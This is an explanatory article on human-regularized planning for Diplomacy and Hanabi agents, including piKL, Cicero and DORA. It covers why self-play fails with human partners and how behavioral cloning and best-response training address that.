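# Human-regularized planning in Diplomacy and Hanabi agents

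## Diplomacy, Hanabi and the basic terms

Human-regularized planning is a method for building game-playing agents that people can cooperate with. Before acting, the agent searches for moves that lead to a high score, minus a penalty for straying from a model of how people play. That model is usually a neural network trained on records of human games to predict human moves. Researchers at Meta AI, with colleagues at MIT and Oxford, developed the method under the name piKL and built agents for the board game Diplomacy and the card game Hanabi. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) presents Diplodocus, which plays Diplomacy without messages. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) presents Cicero, which also negotiates with the other players in English.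 *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) presents piKL3, which plays Hanabi. An agent does badly at either game if the people it plays with cannot make sense of its moves.

### Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players each lead one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War. The map has 75 provinces, and 34 of them are supply centers. A power may keep one army or fleet for each supply center it controls. Russia starts with four centers, the other six powers start with three each, and the remaining twelve start unowned. A player who controls 18 centers, a majority, wins outright.

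Each turn, players secretly write an order for each of their units, then reveal all the orders at once. A unit can hold its province, move to a neighboring one, or support another unit. Fleets at sea can also carry armies across water in a convoy. The only element of chance is the draw for countries at the start.

Every unit has the same strength, and a province can hold only one. Under Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), an unsupported unit therefore cannot push out another unsupported unit. If two unsupported units move to the same empty province, they "bounce" and both stay where they were. To push a unit out, a player needs support, which means that a second unit gives up its own move to add its strength to the first. A unit with one supporter has a strength of two and beats an unsupported defender. The supporter may belong to a different player, and the rules do not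 let anyone refuse such help.

*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles et al., 2020) gives an example on the French border. France orders its army in Paris into Burgundy. The army gets in if the German army in Munich stays put, but the two armies bounce if Germany also orders Munich into Burgundy. France can win the fight two against one by having its army in Marseilles support the move. Italy can prevent this by moving an army from Piedmont against Marseilles, which cuts the French support even if the attack fails and makes the fight for Burgundy one against one again. So Germany can keep France out of Burgundy only if Italy uses a move to help, and Germany has to give Italy some reason to do that.

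Players negotiate before each turn, usually in private and in pairs, but their agreements are not binding. In an example from the rulebook, Russia promises Germany that it will move its army out of Prussia. Germany orders its army from Berlin to Prussia and its fleet from Kiel to Berlin. The Russian army stays in Prussia, so neither German unit can move.

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, measured how much Diplomacy agents gain from making agreements and from breaking them. They gave some agents that could not otherwise communicate a protocol for proposing and accepting joint moves. When agreements were binding, agents that could make them won up to 2.49 times as often as otherwise identical agents that could not. When agents could break their agreements, even agents that deviated in simple ways won almost three times as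 often as those that kept their word. This advantage shrank sharply once the other agents retaliated against deviators. The results are limited evidence about people because all the players were agents using a formal protocol, but human players face the same tension between keeping agreements and gaining from breaking them.

Full-press Diplomacy allows free private talks between players, while no-press Diplomacy allows no messages. No-press players still communicate through their orders. According to *No Press Diplomacy* (2019), they support another power's unit to propose an alliance, or order a convoy to Switzerland to propose a draw. Units can't enter Switzerland, so the convoy order has no effect on the board.

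Most games end without an outright winner, and the result then depends on the scoring system. The official rules let all survivors share a draw equally. The agents here mostly played under sum-of-squares scoring, in which player *i*, with $C_i$ supply centers, receives

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}$$

Suppose a game stops with five powers alive, holding 10, 8, 6, 5 and 5 centers. The squares of these numbers add up to 250, so the leader gets 100/250, or 40% of the score. The others get 25.6%, 14.4%, 10% and 10%. The leader has only 29% of the centers, so the scoring favors larger powers. A power that wins outright gets 100%.

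The seven players' scores always add up to 100%, so the average score is one seventh, or 14.3%. An agent exactly as good as six equal opponents will average that score over many games. Cicero averaged 25.8% in an online league of human players, which left the other six players an average of 12.4%.

### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative game. In the two-player version, which the human-regularized agents play, the partners try to build five stacks of cards, one for each color, each running in order from 1 to 5. The deck has 50 cards, and each color has three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and one 5. Each player holds five cards facing outward, so they see their partner's cards but not their own.

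On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays a card. To give a hint, the player names one color or one rank and points to every card in the partner's hand that matches it, so the partner also learns which cards do not match. The hint must match at least one card, and it uses one of eight shared hint tokens. Discarding a card returns one token. If a played card is the next one its stack needs, the team scores a point, and completing a stack also returns a token. If it does not fit, the card is lost, along with one of the team's three lives. Once the deck runs out, each player gets one more turn. The maximum score is 25.

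Hint tokens are scarce: *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) gives a maximum of 29 hints in a game. There are 25 cards to play, each with a color and a rank to identify, so a team that spells out both for every card will run out of hints before playing them all.

Researchers have used two ways to score a Hanabi game in which the team loses its third life. Under the published rules, the score drops to zero. Much of the research before 2019 instead counted the cards already on the table. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) calls these strict and partial scoring. The choice affects which plays are best. Suppose that on the last turn the team has one life left and 17 points, and a player holds a card that might fit. Under partial scoring, the player should always try it, because a failure loses no points. Under strict scoring, success raises the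 score to 18 but failure drops it to zero, so playing the card is better than keeping 17 points only if the chance that it fits is above 17/18, or about 94%. Scores from the two systems are not comparable, as Hu and colleagues note about an earlier test with people that used partial scoring. Their own experiments used strict scoring.

A two-player version of a case from Bard and colleagues shows how partners manage with so few tokens. The yellow 1 is already on the table and the other stacks are empty. Your partner sees that you hold a red 1, which you could play now, and a second yellow 1, which is useless. If your partner hinted "1", they would point to both cards and you wouldn't know which to play. So your partner says "red" and points to one card.

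Taken literally, the hint gives you very little information. Three of the ten red cards in the deck are 1s, so if you can see no other red cards, the chance that yours is playable is 30%. A cautious player would leave it alone. But your partner spent a token on the hint, and would have little reason to point out a single red card this early unless you could play it, so you play it. The choice of color also suggests that another of your cards is a 1 that you should not play, because a partner who wanted you to play a 1 would normally have said "1".

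Experienced players routinely read more into a hint than its literal content. Fukushima and colleagues studied 9,017 plays by people in 425 two-player games on the online platform hanab.live, and calculated each play's chance of failure from the literal hints and visible cards alone. The plays failed 26.2 percentage points less often than this calculation predicted. The gap is probably near the upper end, because the hanab.live community publishes its own system of conventions, and casual players may read less into a hint. Plays and discards can also carry messages. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) points out that these are harder to interpret, because a teammate may have played a card simply to score, or by mistake.

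### Policies, search and conventions

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A policy for France might send Paris to Burgundy 60% of the time and keep the army at home the other 40%. Diplomacy players need some randomness because opponents can exploit predictable orders. An action in Diplomacy is a complete set of orders, one for each unit. A unit has 26 legal orders on average, so a player with ten units has about 10<sup>14</sup> actions to choose from. A player in two-player Hanabi has at most 20 (five plays, five discards, ten hints), but the situation in Hanabi includes everything the player has seen since the first turn.

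A *value function* is a learned estimate of the score a player can expect from a given position. In the earlier example, the leader with 10 centers would score 40% if the game stopped now. If the game continues, a good value function may give a lower estimate, since other players often team up against whoever is ahead.

*Search* means trying out candidate actions in simulation before choosing one. For Diplomacy, Anthony and colleagues write the value of an action one turn ahead as

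$$Q_i(a_i \mid s) = \mathbb{E}_{a_{-i} \sim \pi_{-i}}\left[ V_i\big(T(s, a_i, a_{-i})\big) \right]$$

Here *s* is the current board and $a_i$ is the set of orders that player *i* is considering. The orders of the other six players, $a_{-i}$, come from their policies $\pi_{-i}$. The rules, *T*, turn all these orders into a new board, and the value function $V_i$ estimates what that board is worth to player *i*. The agent samples the others' orders many times and averages the resulting values. It cannot evaluate 10<sup>14</sup> actions, so it considers only a small set that a policy network rates as likely; Diplodocus uses up to 30 for each player. A Hanabi agent does not know its own cards, so it samples hands that fit what it has seen, simulates each game to the end, and picks the action with the best average score.

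The weak point of this approach is $\pi_{-i}$, the policies assumed for the other players. If these differ from how the other players actually play, the agent averages over the wrong distribution of futures. Much of the work on human-regularized agents focuses on this term.

A *best response* is the policy that scores highest when the other players' policies are fixed. If a Hanabi partner plays any card as soon as someone hints at it, the best response is to hint only at playable cards. If the partner waits until both color and rank are certain, the best response includes many more hints, some of them given early to protect a 5 from being discarded. But if the eager partner received that early hint, they would play the 5 too soon and the team would lose a life. Anthony and colleagues note that a best response can be arbitrarily poor against policies other than the one it responds to.

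In *self-play*, an agent trains by playing with copies of itself. Seven copies of one network play the seven powers in Diplomacy, or two copies play Hanabi as partners, and the copies improve together.

An *equilibrium* is a set of policies from which no single player gains by deviating alone, but those policies can still perform badly. An example, following Bard and colleagues, is two Hanabi players who never try to tell each other anything and would ignore a hint if one came. If one starts giving hints, the other ignores them. If one starts paying attention to hints, the other gives none. Neither can raise their low score alone, so they are in equilibrium.

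A *convention* is a shared way of acting, or of interpreting actions, that works because partners expect it, though another way could have worked as well. The convoy to Switzerland is a nearly pure example, because the order has no effect on the board and players could have picked any other impossible order to propose a draw. Playing a card in Hanabi when a partner singles it out is also a convention, though a less arbitrary one. Conventions also make the absence of a hint informative. If your partner always points out playable cards, then a card that nobody has mentioned for several turns is probably not playable.

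### Competitive, cooperative and mixed-motive games

How much all of this matters depends on how far the players' interests coincide. In a purely competitive game, such as chess, Go or two-player poker, one player's gain is the other's loss. If such a game is balanced, a player who follows an equilibrium policy will not lose on average against any opponent, even without knowing anything about the opponent's habits.

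Hanabi is fully cooperative. The players share one score, so they have no reason to mislead each other. The difficulty lies in coordination, because a hint helps only if the partner interprets it correctly.

Diplomacy is a mixed-motive game, in which players' interests partly align and partly conflict. The scores always add up to 100%, so the game is zero-sum in that sense, but two players can still gain together at the expense of a third. This would be impossible with only two players left. In the earlier example of five powers with 10, 8, 6, 5 and 5 centers, if the two smallest cooperate and each take one center from the leader, the leader's score falls from 40% to 27.1% and the allies' scores rise from 10% to 15.3% each. Either ally might do better still by betraying the other a turn later.

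Self-play without human data was enough for superhuman six-player poker, so having more than two players does not by itself make human data necessary. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest in the Cicero paper that self-play may have been enough because poker offers few opportunities to cooperate. Players often fold until only two remain in a hand, and the rules forbid collusion, which is central to Diplomacy.

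## Why self-play fails with human partners

Self-play has produced agents that beat the best human players at chess, Go and poker, so it was an obvious method to try on Diplomacy and Hanabi. But a self-play agent learns a policy that does well with copies of itself. In some games that policy also does well against other players, but in games that involve cooperation it may not, and two very small games show why.

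### Matching pennies: a game with a guarantee

In matching pennies, players A and B each show heads or tails at the same moment. A wins a point from B if the coins match and loses a point to B if they differ. If A shows heads with probability *p* and B shows heads with probability *q*, A's average score per round is

$$(2p-1)(2q-1)$$

If A shows heads 60% of the time, B can show tails every time, and A then loses 0.2 points per round on average. B can exploit any lean toward heads or tails in the same way. If A shows heads half the time, A's average score is zero whatever B does. The same reasoning applies to B, so the only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random with equal odds.

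Two copies that kept switching to the best response against each other would cycle between heads and tails, but their play would average out to the 50–50 equilibrium. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes a standard training procedure whose average policy over all rounds converges to an equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game.

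In matching pennies, an agent that shows heads and tails with equal probability misses only some winnings by not knowing people's habits. Against someone who shows heads 70% of the time, it breaks even on average, while an agent that knew about this habit could show heads every time and win an average of 0.4 points per round.

Larger two-player zero-sum games can have several equilibria, but it does not matter which one self-play finds. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) explain in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* that every equilibrium policy in such a game secures the best score a player can guarantee against any opponent.

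### Left or right: a game without a guarantee

Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each keeps to their own left or right. Both score 1 if they choose the same side and 0 if they don't. "Both left" and "both right" are equilibria, and each earns both drivers the maximum score.

Suppose an untrained network happens to go left 55% of the time. Its copy does the same, so going left scores 0.55 on average and going right scores 0.45. Training therefore shifts the network toward left, which makes left score even better, until both copies always go left. A network that starts out slightly favoring right ends up always going right. Both training runs finish with a perfect score of 1.

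If 90% of people go right, the agent that learned to go left scores 0.1 with them, and the agent that learned to go right scores 0.9. The left-going agent would have done better without training, since its initial network would have scored 0.46 with the same people.

More training can't help this agent, because it already has the highest possible training score and the rules don't favor either side. To learn which side people use, it needs some information about people. Game theorists call this the problem of equilibrium selection. The game has several equilibria, and a player has to pick the one the others are playing. In the Diplodocus paper, Bakhtin and colleagues conclude more generally that once a game involves cooperation, self-play alone no longer guarantees good results with people, even with infinite computing power. Their clearest example is that agents that learned to talk to each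 other from scratch would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

Self-play can also favor conventions that are especially risky with unfamiliar partners. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two partners each choose option 1, 2 or 3. They get 2 points if both choose 1 or both choose 2, and lose 2 points if one chooses 1 and the other chooses 2. If either chooses 3, they get 1 point. Self-play maximizes the score, so each run settles on option 1 or option 2. When separately trained agents meet, half the pairs match and half clash, for an average of zero. Two agents that always chose option 3 would get 1 point every time.

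### Diplomacy: the DORA experiments

Diplomacy players cooperate mainly through support orders, and a support order works only if it names the move the other player makes. Suppose France and Germany both want an English army out of Belgium. Germany orders its army in the Ruhr to support a French move from Burgundy, but France attacks from Picardy instead. The attack fails, although either plan would have worked if both players had followed it. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues note in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) that each way of coordinating can be a stable equilibrium, and that an agent used to one will do poorly among players who use another. They tested this with DORA, an agent that learned no-press Diplomacy without any human games.

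DORA trains a policy network, which proposes orders, and a value network. In each position, the policy network samples 250 sets of orders for each player, and DORA keeps the 50 that the network rates most likely. A procedure called regret matching then plays out the turn 256 times with these candidates, using the value network to score the resulting boards. After each repetition, it gives more weight to orders that would have done better than the ones it had been playing. Its average play approximates an equilibrium for that turn. The copies draw their orders from this equilibrium, except that one time in ten they pick a candidate at random. Both networks then train on the result.

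The policy network might never propose some excellent orders. Bakhtin and colleagues show a position that looks strong for France, except that two of Austria's possible sets of orders would push a French unit out of Tyrolia. Random sampling has about a one-in-a-million chance of finding either of them. So DORA also uses a step called "double oracle", which takes sets of orders that already do well, changes the orders of a few neighboring units, and adds the best variant to the candidates if it improves on the current equilibrium.

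The researchers first trained DORA on France against Austria, a popular two-player variant that uses the full map and the usual rules. Because the variant is also zero-sum, the guarantee from matching pennies applies in principle. The researchers invited several of the variant's top players, who could play as many practice games as they wanted before the official ones. DORA won all 13 official games as Austria and 73% of its 13 games as France, the harder side, for 87% overall. Correcting for the luck in DORA's own random choices lowered the overall figure to 78%.

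That record is superhuman, but DORA had not reached an exact equilibrium. An agent trained solely to beat DORA won 90.5% of their games. Top players with unlimited practice did not exploit DORA's weaknesses well enough to win.

For the seven-player game, the researchers trained a new DORA agent and compared it with two agents built on human games. DipNet, from *No Press Diplomacy*, imitates human players. SearchBot adds one-turn search to networks trained on human data. In each test game, one agent played a single power and six copies of another agent played the rest, so an agent as strong as its opponents would average 14.3%.

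| Single agent | Among six DipNets | Among six SearchBots | Among six DORAs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | – |

One DORA agent playing against six SearchBots did somewhat worse than average, while one SearchBot playing against six DORAs was almost wiped out. DORA beat the weaker DipNet agents, but SearchBot scored more than twice as much against them as DORA did.

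Poor play by DORA would not explain why SearchBot does so badly among six DORAs. DORA may still be weak at the seven-player game, since its networks were smaller than in the two-player version because the games take four to five times as long to simulate. The researchers also trained a second DORA in the same way from a different random start. A single copy of one DORA scored 7.5% among six copies of the other, and 3.2% when the roles were reversed. A difference in skill can't account for both results. Each run had apparently settled on its own way of playing, which outsiders could not fit into.

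Another version of the agent started from networks trained on human games and kept choosing its candidate orders from the human-trained policy. It scored 36.3% against six SearchBots but only 3.2% against six DORAs. The starting point evidently affects which equilibrium self-play reaches, and a human starting point leads to one that works much better with human-like agents. However, Bakhtin and colleagues later found that such agents still drift away from policies compatible with people. All the opponents in these seven-player tests were programs, so the results are only indirect evidence about play with humans.

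Paquette and colleagues had already found signs of this drift when they continued training their clone, DipNet, through self-play. In games among copies of the original clone, 7.4% of support orders went to another power's units, and 10.2% of those made the difference between success and failure. After self-play, 9.1% of support orders went to another power's units, but only 5.3% of those made the difference. As a share of all support orders, useful help to other powers fell by about a third.

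Despite the decline, the two versions had similar ratings, and a single self-play agent among six clones won 14.0% of its games outright, compared with 6.2% for a single clone among six self-play agents. The cause may also differ from DORA's, since an agent can be a poor partner either because it stops cooperating or because it cooperates in an unfamiliar way. Paquette and colleagues liken the result to the prisoner's dilemma, in which simple reinforcement learning tends to teach agents to be selfish.

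### Hanabi: strangers from the same training method

Selfishness cannot explain the failure in Hanabi, because the partners share one score. In a common test called *cross-play*, researchers train several agents separately with the same method and then pair them up. If the agents cannot work with each other, they are unlikely to work with people.

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) tested SAD, then the leading self-play method for Hanabi. They trained 12 agents, using four network designs with three random starts each. The agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 when playing with the partner they had trained with, but only 2.52 when paired with one of the other 11 agents.

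The researchers traced some of the failures to agents using the same hint to mean different things. One agent hinted at a particular color to tell its partner to discard their first card, whatever that card's color. Its new partner took the hint as an instruction to play the second card. Either meaning works if both partners use it.

Hu and colleagues then tested agents with 20 people from a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with a self-play agent and one with an Other-Play agent, which had trained with partners whose card colors were relabeled at random. Both agents played the same 20 decks, so neither got easier cards, and no one played the same deck twice. Teams with the self-play agent averaged 9.15 points and lost all three lives in 17 of their 20 games. Teams with the Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 points and lost all three lives in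 nine. The Other-Play agent scored higher on 15 of the decks, tied on two and scored lower on three. These averages include points from games in which the team lost all its lives, which would count as zero under strict scoring.

The researchers had picked the self-play agent in this test for its unusually good cross-play results. It scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starts, but it still did badly with people. A high cross-play score therefore does not mean that an agent can play with humans, although a low one is a bad sign. Fukushima and colleagues draw a similar lesson from earlier research, including a study of the cooperative cooking game Overcooked in which self-play agents also failed with people.

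Recent experiments show that self-play agents can learn to play with agents they did not train with. Forkel and colleagues trained Hanabi agents with a common algorithm that gives a bonus for keeping the policy random. With a small bonus, two-player agents scored 24.51 with their own training partners and 15.45 in cross-play, where they were paired with agents from other training runs. In games with four or five players, cross-play scores fell to about 0.3. With a larger bonus, the two-player agents scored 24.48 with their own partners and 24.45 in cross-play.

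Forkel and colleagues also proved that, in an idealized form of training, a large enough bonus leads every run to the same policy, which treats interchangeable options alike. In the left-or-right game, such a policy would have to pick each side half the time. It would score 0.5 with any partner, including people, while an agent that knew which side people use would score 0.9. Unlike the sides of the road, Hanabi hints have literal meanings, and an agent that relies on them may do fairly well with strangers. But these experiments paired agents only with other agents, so they don't show how well the new policies match human conventions.

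Cross-play between agents that differ only in their random seeds seems to be a fair substitute for cross-play between agents from independent teams, although the evidence comes from one method and one game. Independent teams would write their programs differently, which could cause further clashes. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested this with Other-Play agents in the cooperative game Yokai. They varied details of the program to imitate separate teams and kept the 11 versions that learned to play competently. Agents from the same version averaged 4.89 points in cross-play, and agents from different versions averaged 4.85.

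### Six-player poker as a test of the argument

The success of self-play in six-player poker seems to contradict all this. Pluribus, which Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook built together, trained without human examples (Facebook AI, 2019). Carnegie Mellon reports that it came out ahead over 10,000 hands against 13 professionals, who played five at a time and had each won more than $1 million at poker. Like DORA among the six SearchBots, Pluribus was a single self-play agent at a table of outsiders, but it won.

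The guarantee covers only two-player zero-sum games, so this result did not follow from it. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) offers an explanation based on games that break down into separate two-player contests, one for each pair of players, where each player's total score is the sum of their results against every opponent. If a larger game is close to this form, and its equilibrium policies are also close to equilibrium in the separate contests, then self-play policies can lose only a limited amount to new opponents. The researchers conjecture that Texas hold'em, the kind of poker Pluribus played, is such a game. In tests on Leduc poker, a much smaller game, they found that such contests closely approximate the game as a standard self-play algorithm plays it.

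Diplomacy does not split into two-player contests in this way. In the Belgium example, the French attack alone would bounce and the German support alone would do nothing, but together they push the English army out. England's loss depends on whether France and Germany act together, so it is not the sum of separate contests with each. Poker's ban on collusion rules out joint attacks like this.

Whether self-play is enough depends on how much players must coordinate with others to do well, and on how many ways they can coordinate. Seven-player Diplomacy and two-player Hanabi both allow many ways to coordinate.

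### Learning a convention from a few observations

If an agent only needs to learn which equilibrium people use, a little data may be enough. In the left-or-right game, it could watch three drivers and copy the majority. If 90% of people choose right, the agent would also choose right about 97% of the time.

Lerer and Peysakhovich turned this idea into a training method, which they call observationally augmented self-play. The agent still trains with copies of itself, but it also has a set *D* of observed situations *s* and the actions *a* that members of the group took in them. Training aims to maximize

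$$\text{expected score in self-play} \;+\; w \sum_{(s,a)\in D} \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

The second term is higher when the agent's policy π gives the observed actions a high probability, and the weight *w* sets how much the term counts. Self-play teaches the agent how to play well, and the observations steer it toward the group's convention.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated traffic game, in which ten agents cross a grid to reach their goals and lose points for collisions. Across 20 runs of ordinary self-play, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. The researchers then trained a new agent to join nine others that already shared a convention. Twenty observations, two for each driver, were enough for the new agent to learn which side the group used. An agent that only imitated the same 20 observations drove badly, because they were too few to teach it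 how to drive.

A second game had many more possible conventions. A speaker sees which of three landmarks is the goal and sends one of 20 symbols to a listener, who has to go to that landmark. The pair can assign symbols to the landmarks in 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways, and speakers and listeners from separate training runs did not understand each other. A new agent could learn the existing language from a fairly small number of observations. Imitation alone was enough for the speaker, who only has to learn which symbol goes with which landmark, but it failed for the listener, who also has to learn how to move.

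Observations can even lead training to a better equilibrium than self-play would find. In a version of Stag Hunt, two agents can each collect plants worth 1 point, or step on a stag together for 5 points each. Going for the stag works only if the partner does too, and early in training the partner rarely does. Self-play agents learned to collect plants in every run. When training included a moderate number of observations of agents that hunted together, it often led to hunting, and the resulting agents scored higher than pairs that had trained together without such data.

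The method assumes that the group already follows one stable convention, which was true in these experiments because the groups consisted of trained agents. Human players are more varied. An expert and a beginner, for example, may read the same Hanabi hint differently. Lerer and Peysakhovich also considered only games in which nobody gains by breaking a convention. They left games with partly conflicting interests, which would include Diplomacy, to future work.

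## Copying human play and training a partner for the copy

Researchers at Meta trained networks on large records of human games to copy the varied ways people play Diplomacy and Hanabi.

### Behavioral cloning

Behavioral cloning treats copying as a prediction problem. Each recorded move gives the researchers a situation *s* and the action *a* that the player chose in it. The network takes *s* as input and outputs a probability for each action. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to minimize the cross-entropy loss

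$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(s,a)\in D} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where *D* is the set of recorded moves. Lerer and Peysakhovich's method uses the same imitation term, but adds it to the self-play score. If the network gave the player's action a probability of 90%, the move adds 0.11 to the sum. If it gave the action 1%, the move adds 4.6, so it is costly for the network to rule out something people do.

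Suppose 100 people face the same Hanabi situation, and 70 of them play a card while 30 discard it. The network's average loss is lowest, at 0.61, when it assigns these actions probabilities of 70% and 30%. At 90% and 10%, the loss would be 0.76. The clone therefore learns how often people choose each action, not which action is best. Even a perfect clone could guess only 70% of these moves, because people disagree.

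The clone can sample, matching the group by playing the card 70% of the time and discarding it 30% of the time. Or it can always take the most likely action and play the card every time. A number called the temperature allows settings in between. The Diplomacy clone that Jacob and colleagues tested used a temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%. This turns a 60–40 split into about 69–31, so the clone favors common moves more than people do but stays somewhat unpredictable.

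### The records and the Hanabi clone

For Cicero, Bakhtin and colleagues obtained 125,261 games from the website webDiplomacy. Players exchanged messages in 40,408 of them, almost 13 million in all. For Hanabi, Hu and colleagues collected about 240,000 two-player games from BoardGameArena. They took every game from a certain period without filtering out weak players or bad games. Experts tend to play on other sites, so the data probably include few expert games.

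Hu and colleagues trained the Hanabi clone on 235,000 games, used another 1,000 to decide when to stop training, and kept 4,000 for testing. The input is everything one player has seen since the start of the game, so each game provides two examples, one from each seat. They shuffled the names of the five colors each time they drew a game for training, so the clone couldn't learn habits that depend on one particular color.

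The clone's most likely action matched the player's choice for 63.63% of the moves in the test games. Two copies of the clone, always taking their most likely action, averaged 19.72 points together, compared with 15.88 for the human teams in the training data.

The clone scores almost four points higher than the people it copies, and Hu and colleagues give its habit of taking the likeliest action as one reason. Suppose each player gets one move in four wrong, but players make different mistakes in different situations. Most people still choose the right move in any one situation, so a clone that takes the likeliest action makes none of these mistakes. Choosing this way can't remove mistakes that most players share. Another likely reason for the high score is that two copies of the clone read hints in the same way, while two strangers on a website may not.

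### Why clones fall short of strong players

Chess allows a cleaner comparison because the Maia project trained separate clones on players of different strength. According to Jacob and colleagues, the clones of the weakest players seem to play better than the people they copy, because the mistakes average out. But as the players get stronger, their clones improve much less than they do. The clone of players rated 1900 to 1999 is rated hundreds of points below them. Similarly, Go programs that only imitate have not gone beyond a middling expert level, even when trained on games by top players.

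A likely explanation is that strong players calculate what will happen after each candidate move, and the result can depend on one small detail of the position. A clone processes the position once and gives the usual move for positions of that kind. Consistent with this, the strongest chess clone came close to its players' level only in bullet chess, where people have almost no time to calculate.

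The clone's prediction accuracy doesn't show its weakness as a player, because a clone can predict ordinary moves well and still go wrong in the few positions that decide a game. The clone of 1900-rated players predicted 53.2% of their moves, and the clone of 1100-rated players predicted 51.1% of theirs.

In Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues put their clone in a pool of eight agents and drew seven players at random for each game. The clone scored 7.9%, about half of an even share and well behind the agents that searched one turn ahead.

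### Training a best response

Since the clone is a weak player but a fair prediction of what people do, researchers can use it as a training partner. They fix the clone's policy $\pi_{BC}$ and train a new agent to maximize the expected score of the pair:

$$\pi_{BR} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\text{score}(\pi, \pi_{BC})\big]$$

The new agent is a best response to the clone. Because the clone never changes, the agent can treat it as part of the game's rules, and ordinary single-player reinforcement learning is enough. This also avoids the problem in the left-or-right game. If the clone goes right 90% of the time, an agent that starts with a slight preference for left will still learn to go right, because right scores better.

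This method would be optimal if the clone were a perfect model of people. That would be true even if people did not play an equilibrium, because the agent also learns to work around their habitual mistakes.

### The Overcooked experiment

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, tested this method on a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a kitchen and try to deliver as many soups as possible in 400 time steps. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns the team 20 points.

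The researchers designed five kitchens with different coordination problems. In Cramped Room, the cooks easily bump into each other. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is better placed for a different part of the job. Coordination Ring is a narrow loop where the cooks must move without blocking each other. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can make and serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, a long loop, passing onions across the counter works better than carrying them around. These layouts are still a standard test, and *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses them.

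Carroll and colleagues collected 12 to 17 usable games between pairs of people for each kitchen. They split the games in half and trained one clone on each half. One clone served as a training partner. The other, the human proxy, stood in for people in the tests, and only a reference agent trained with it. With so little data, the researchers had to simplify the clones' input to 64 hand-picked features, such as the distance to the nearest onion. The clones still got stuck at times, for example by repeatedly walking into each other, so the researchers made them take a random action after three steps in the same place.

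They then paired several agents with the human proxy:

- a self-play agent;
- an agent from population-based training, in which three agents train with one another and copies of the best replace the worst;
- the first clone itself;
- a best response to the first clone;
- a best response to the human proxy, as a reference.

The reference agent shows how much a well-informed partner could achieve with the proxy. Without it, a low score could just mean that the proxy cooks slowly.

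When the best response trained with a competent clone from the start, it often let the clone do all the work and never learned to cook. In every kitchen except Forced Coordination, the researchers therefore began with self-play, where the agent trained with a copy of itself, and gradually replaced the copy with the clone.

The self-play and population-based agents did very well with their own training partners but much worse with the human proxy, struggling to match even the clone. The best response to the clone did better with the proxy than either of them and came closer to the reference agent.

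Carroll and colleagues also recruited 60 people online. Each person played all five kitchens with one agent: the self-play agent, the population-based agent or the best response. The best response scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and about as high as the better of them in the remaining two. Across all five kitchens, its advantage over both the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population-based agent (p < 0.01) was statistically significant. In some kitchens, people scored higher with it than with other people.

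The researchers left out 41 games that were broken or in which people mostly tested the agent, for example by getting in its way. With those games included, the advantage over the self-play agent just missed significance (p = 0.06).

The agents' behavior helps explain the scores. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent used only one of the two pots and stood waiting at it if its human partner started filling the other. The best response learned to use both. In Coordination Ring, the self-play agent expected traffic to flow in one direction and kept colliding with people until they gave way.

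The advantage was smaller with people than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned to work around the self-play agent's habits, which the proxy could not do. Clone quality probably mattered too. The clone was a poor model of people in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, and the researchers think this limited the best response's performance. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) points out that such clones were trained on little data, and suggests that the game may have run too fast for the recorded players to react.

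Another possible explanation is that a clone behaves more randomly than a self-play partner, so training with it prepares an agent for more situations, whether or not the clone resembles people. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely but did not rule it out. They reasoned that population-based training should also make agents more robust, but it did not help here.

### How a best response exploits the clone

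The clone is a neural network, so it gives probabilities for any input, including situations that never came up in the recorded games. Its outputs there can be arbitrary because training never corrected them. Training a best response involves trying a vast number of moves in search of a higher score, which tends to turn up strange moves that happen to make the clone do something useful.

Suppose Hanabi players almost never repeat a hint that their partner has already received. The clone's training data then contains very few repeated hints, and the clone might react to one by playing its oldest card. If so, the best response can learn to repeat a hint whenever the clone's oldest card is playable. This works every time with the clone but would confuse a person. Hu and colleagues warn that people with such a partner may abandon their usual way of playing, or even quit because the partner seems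 to make no sense.

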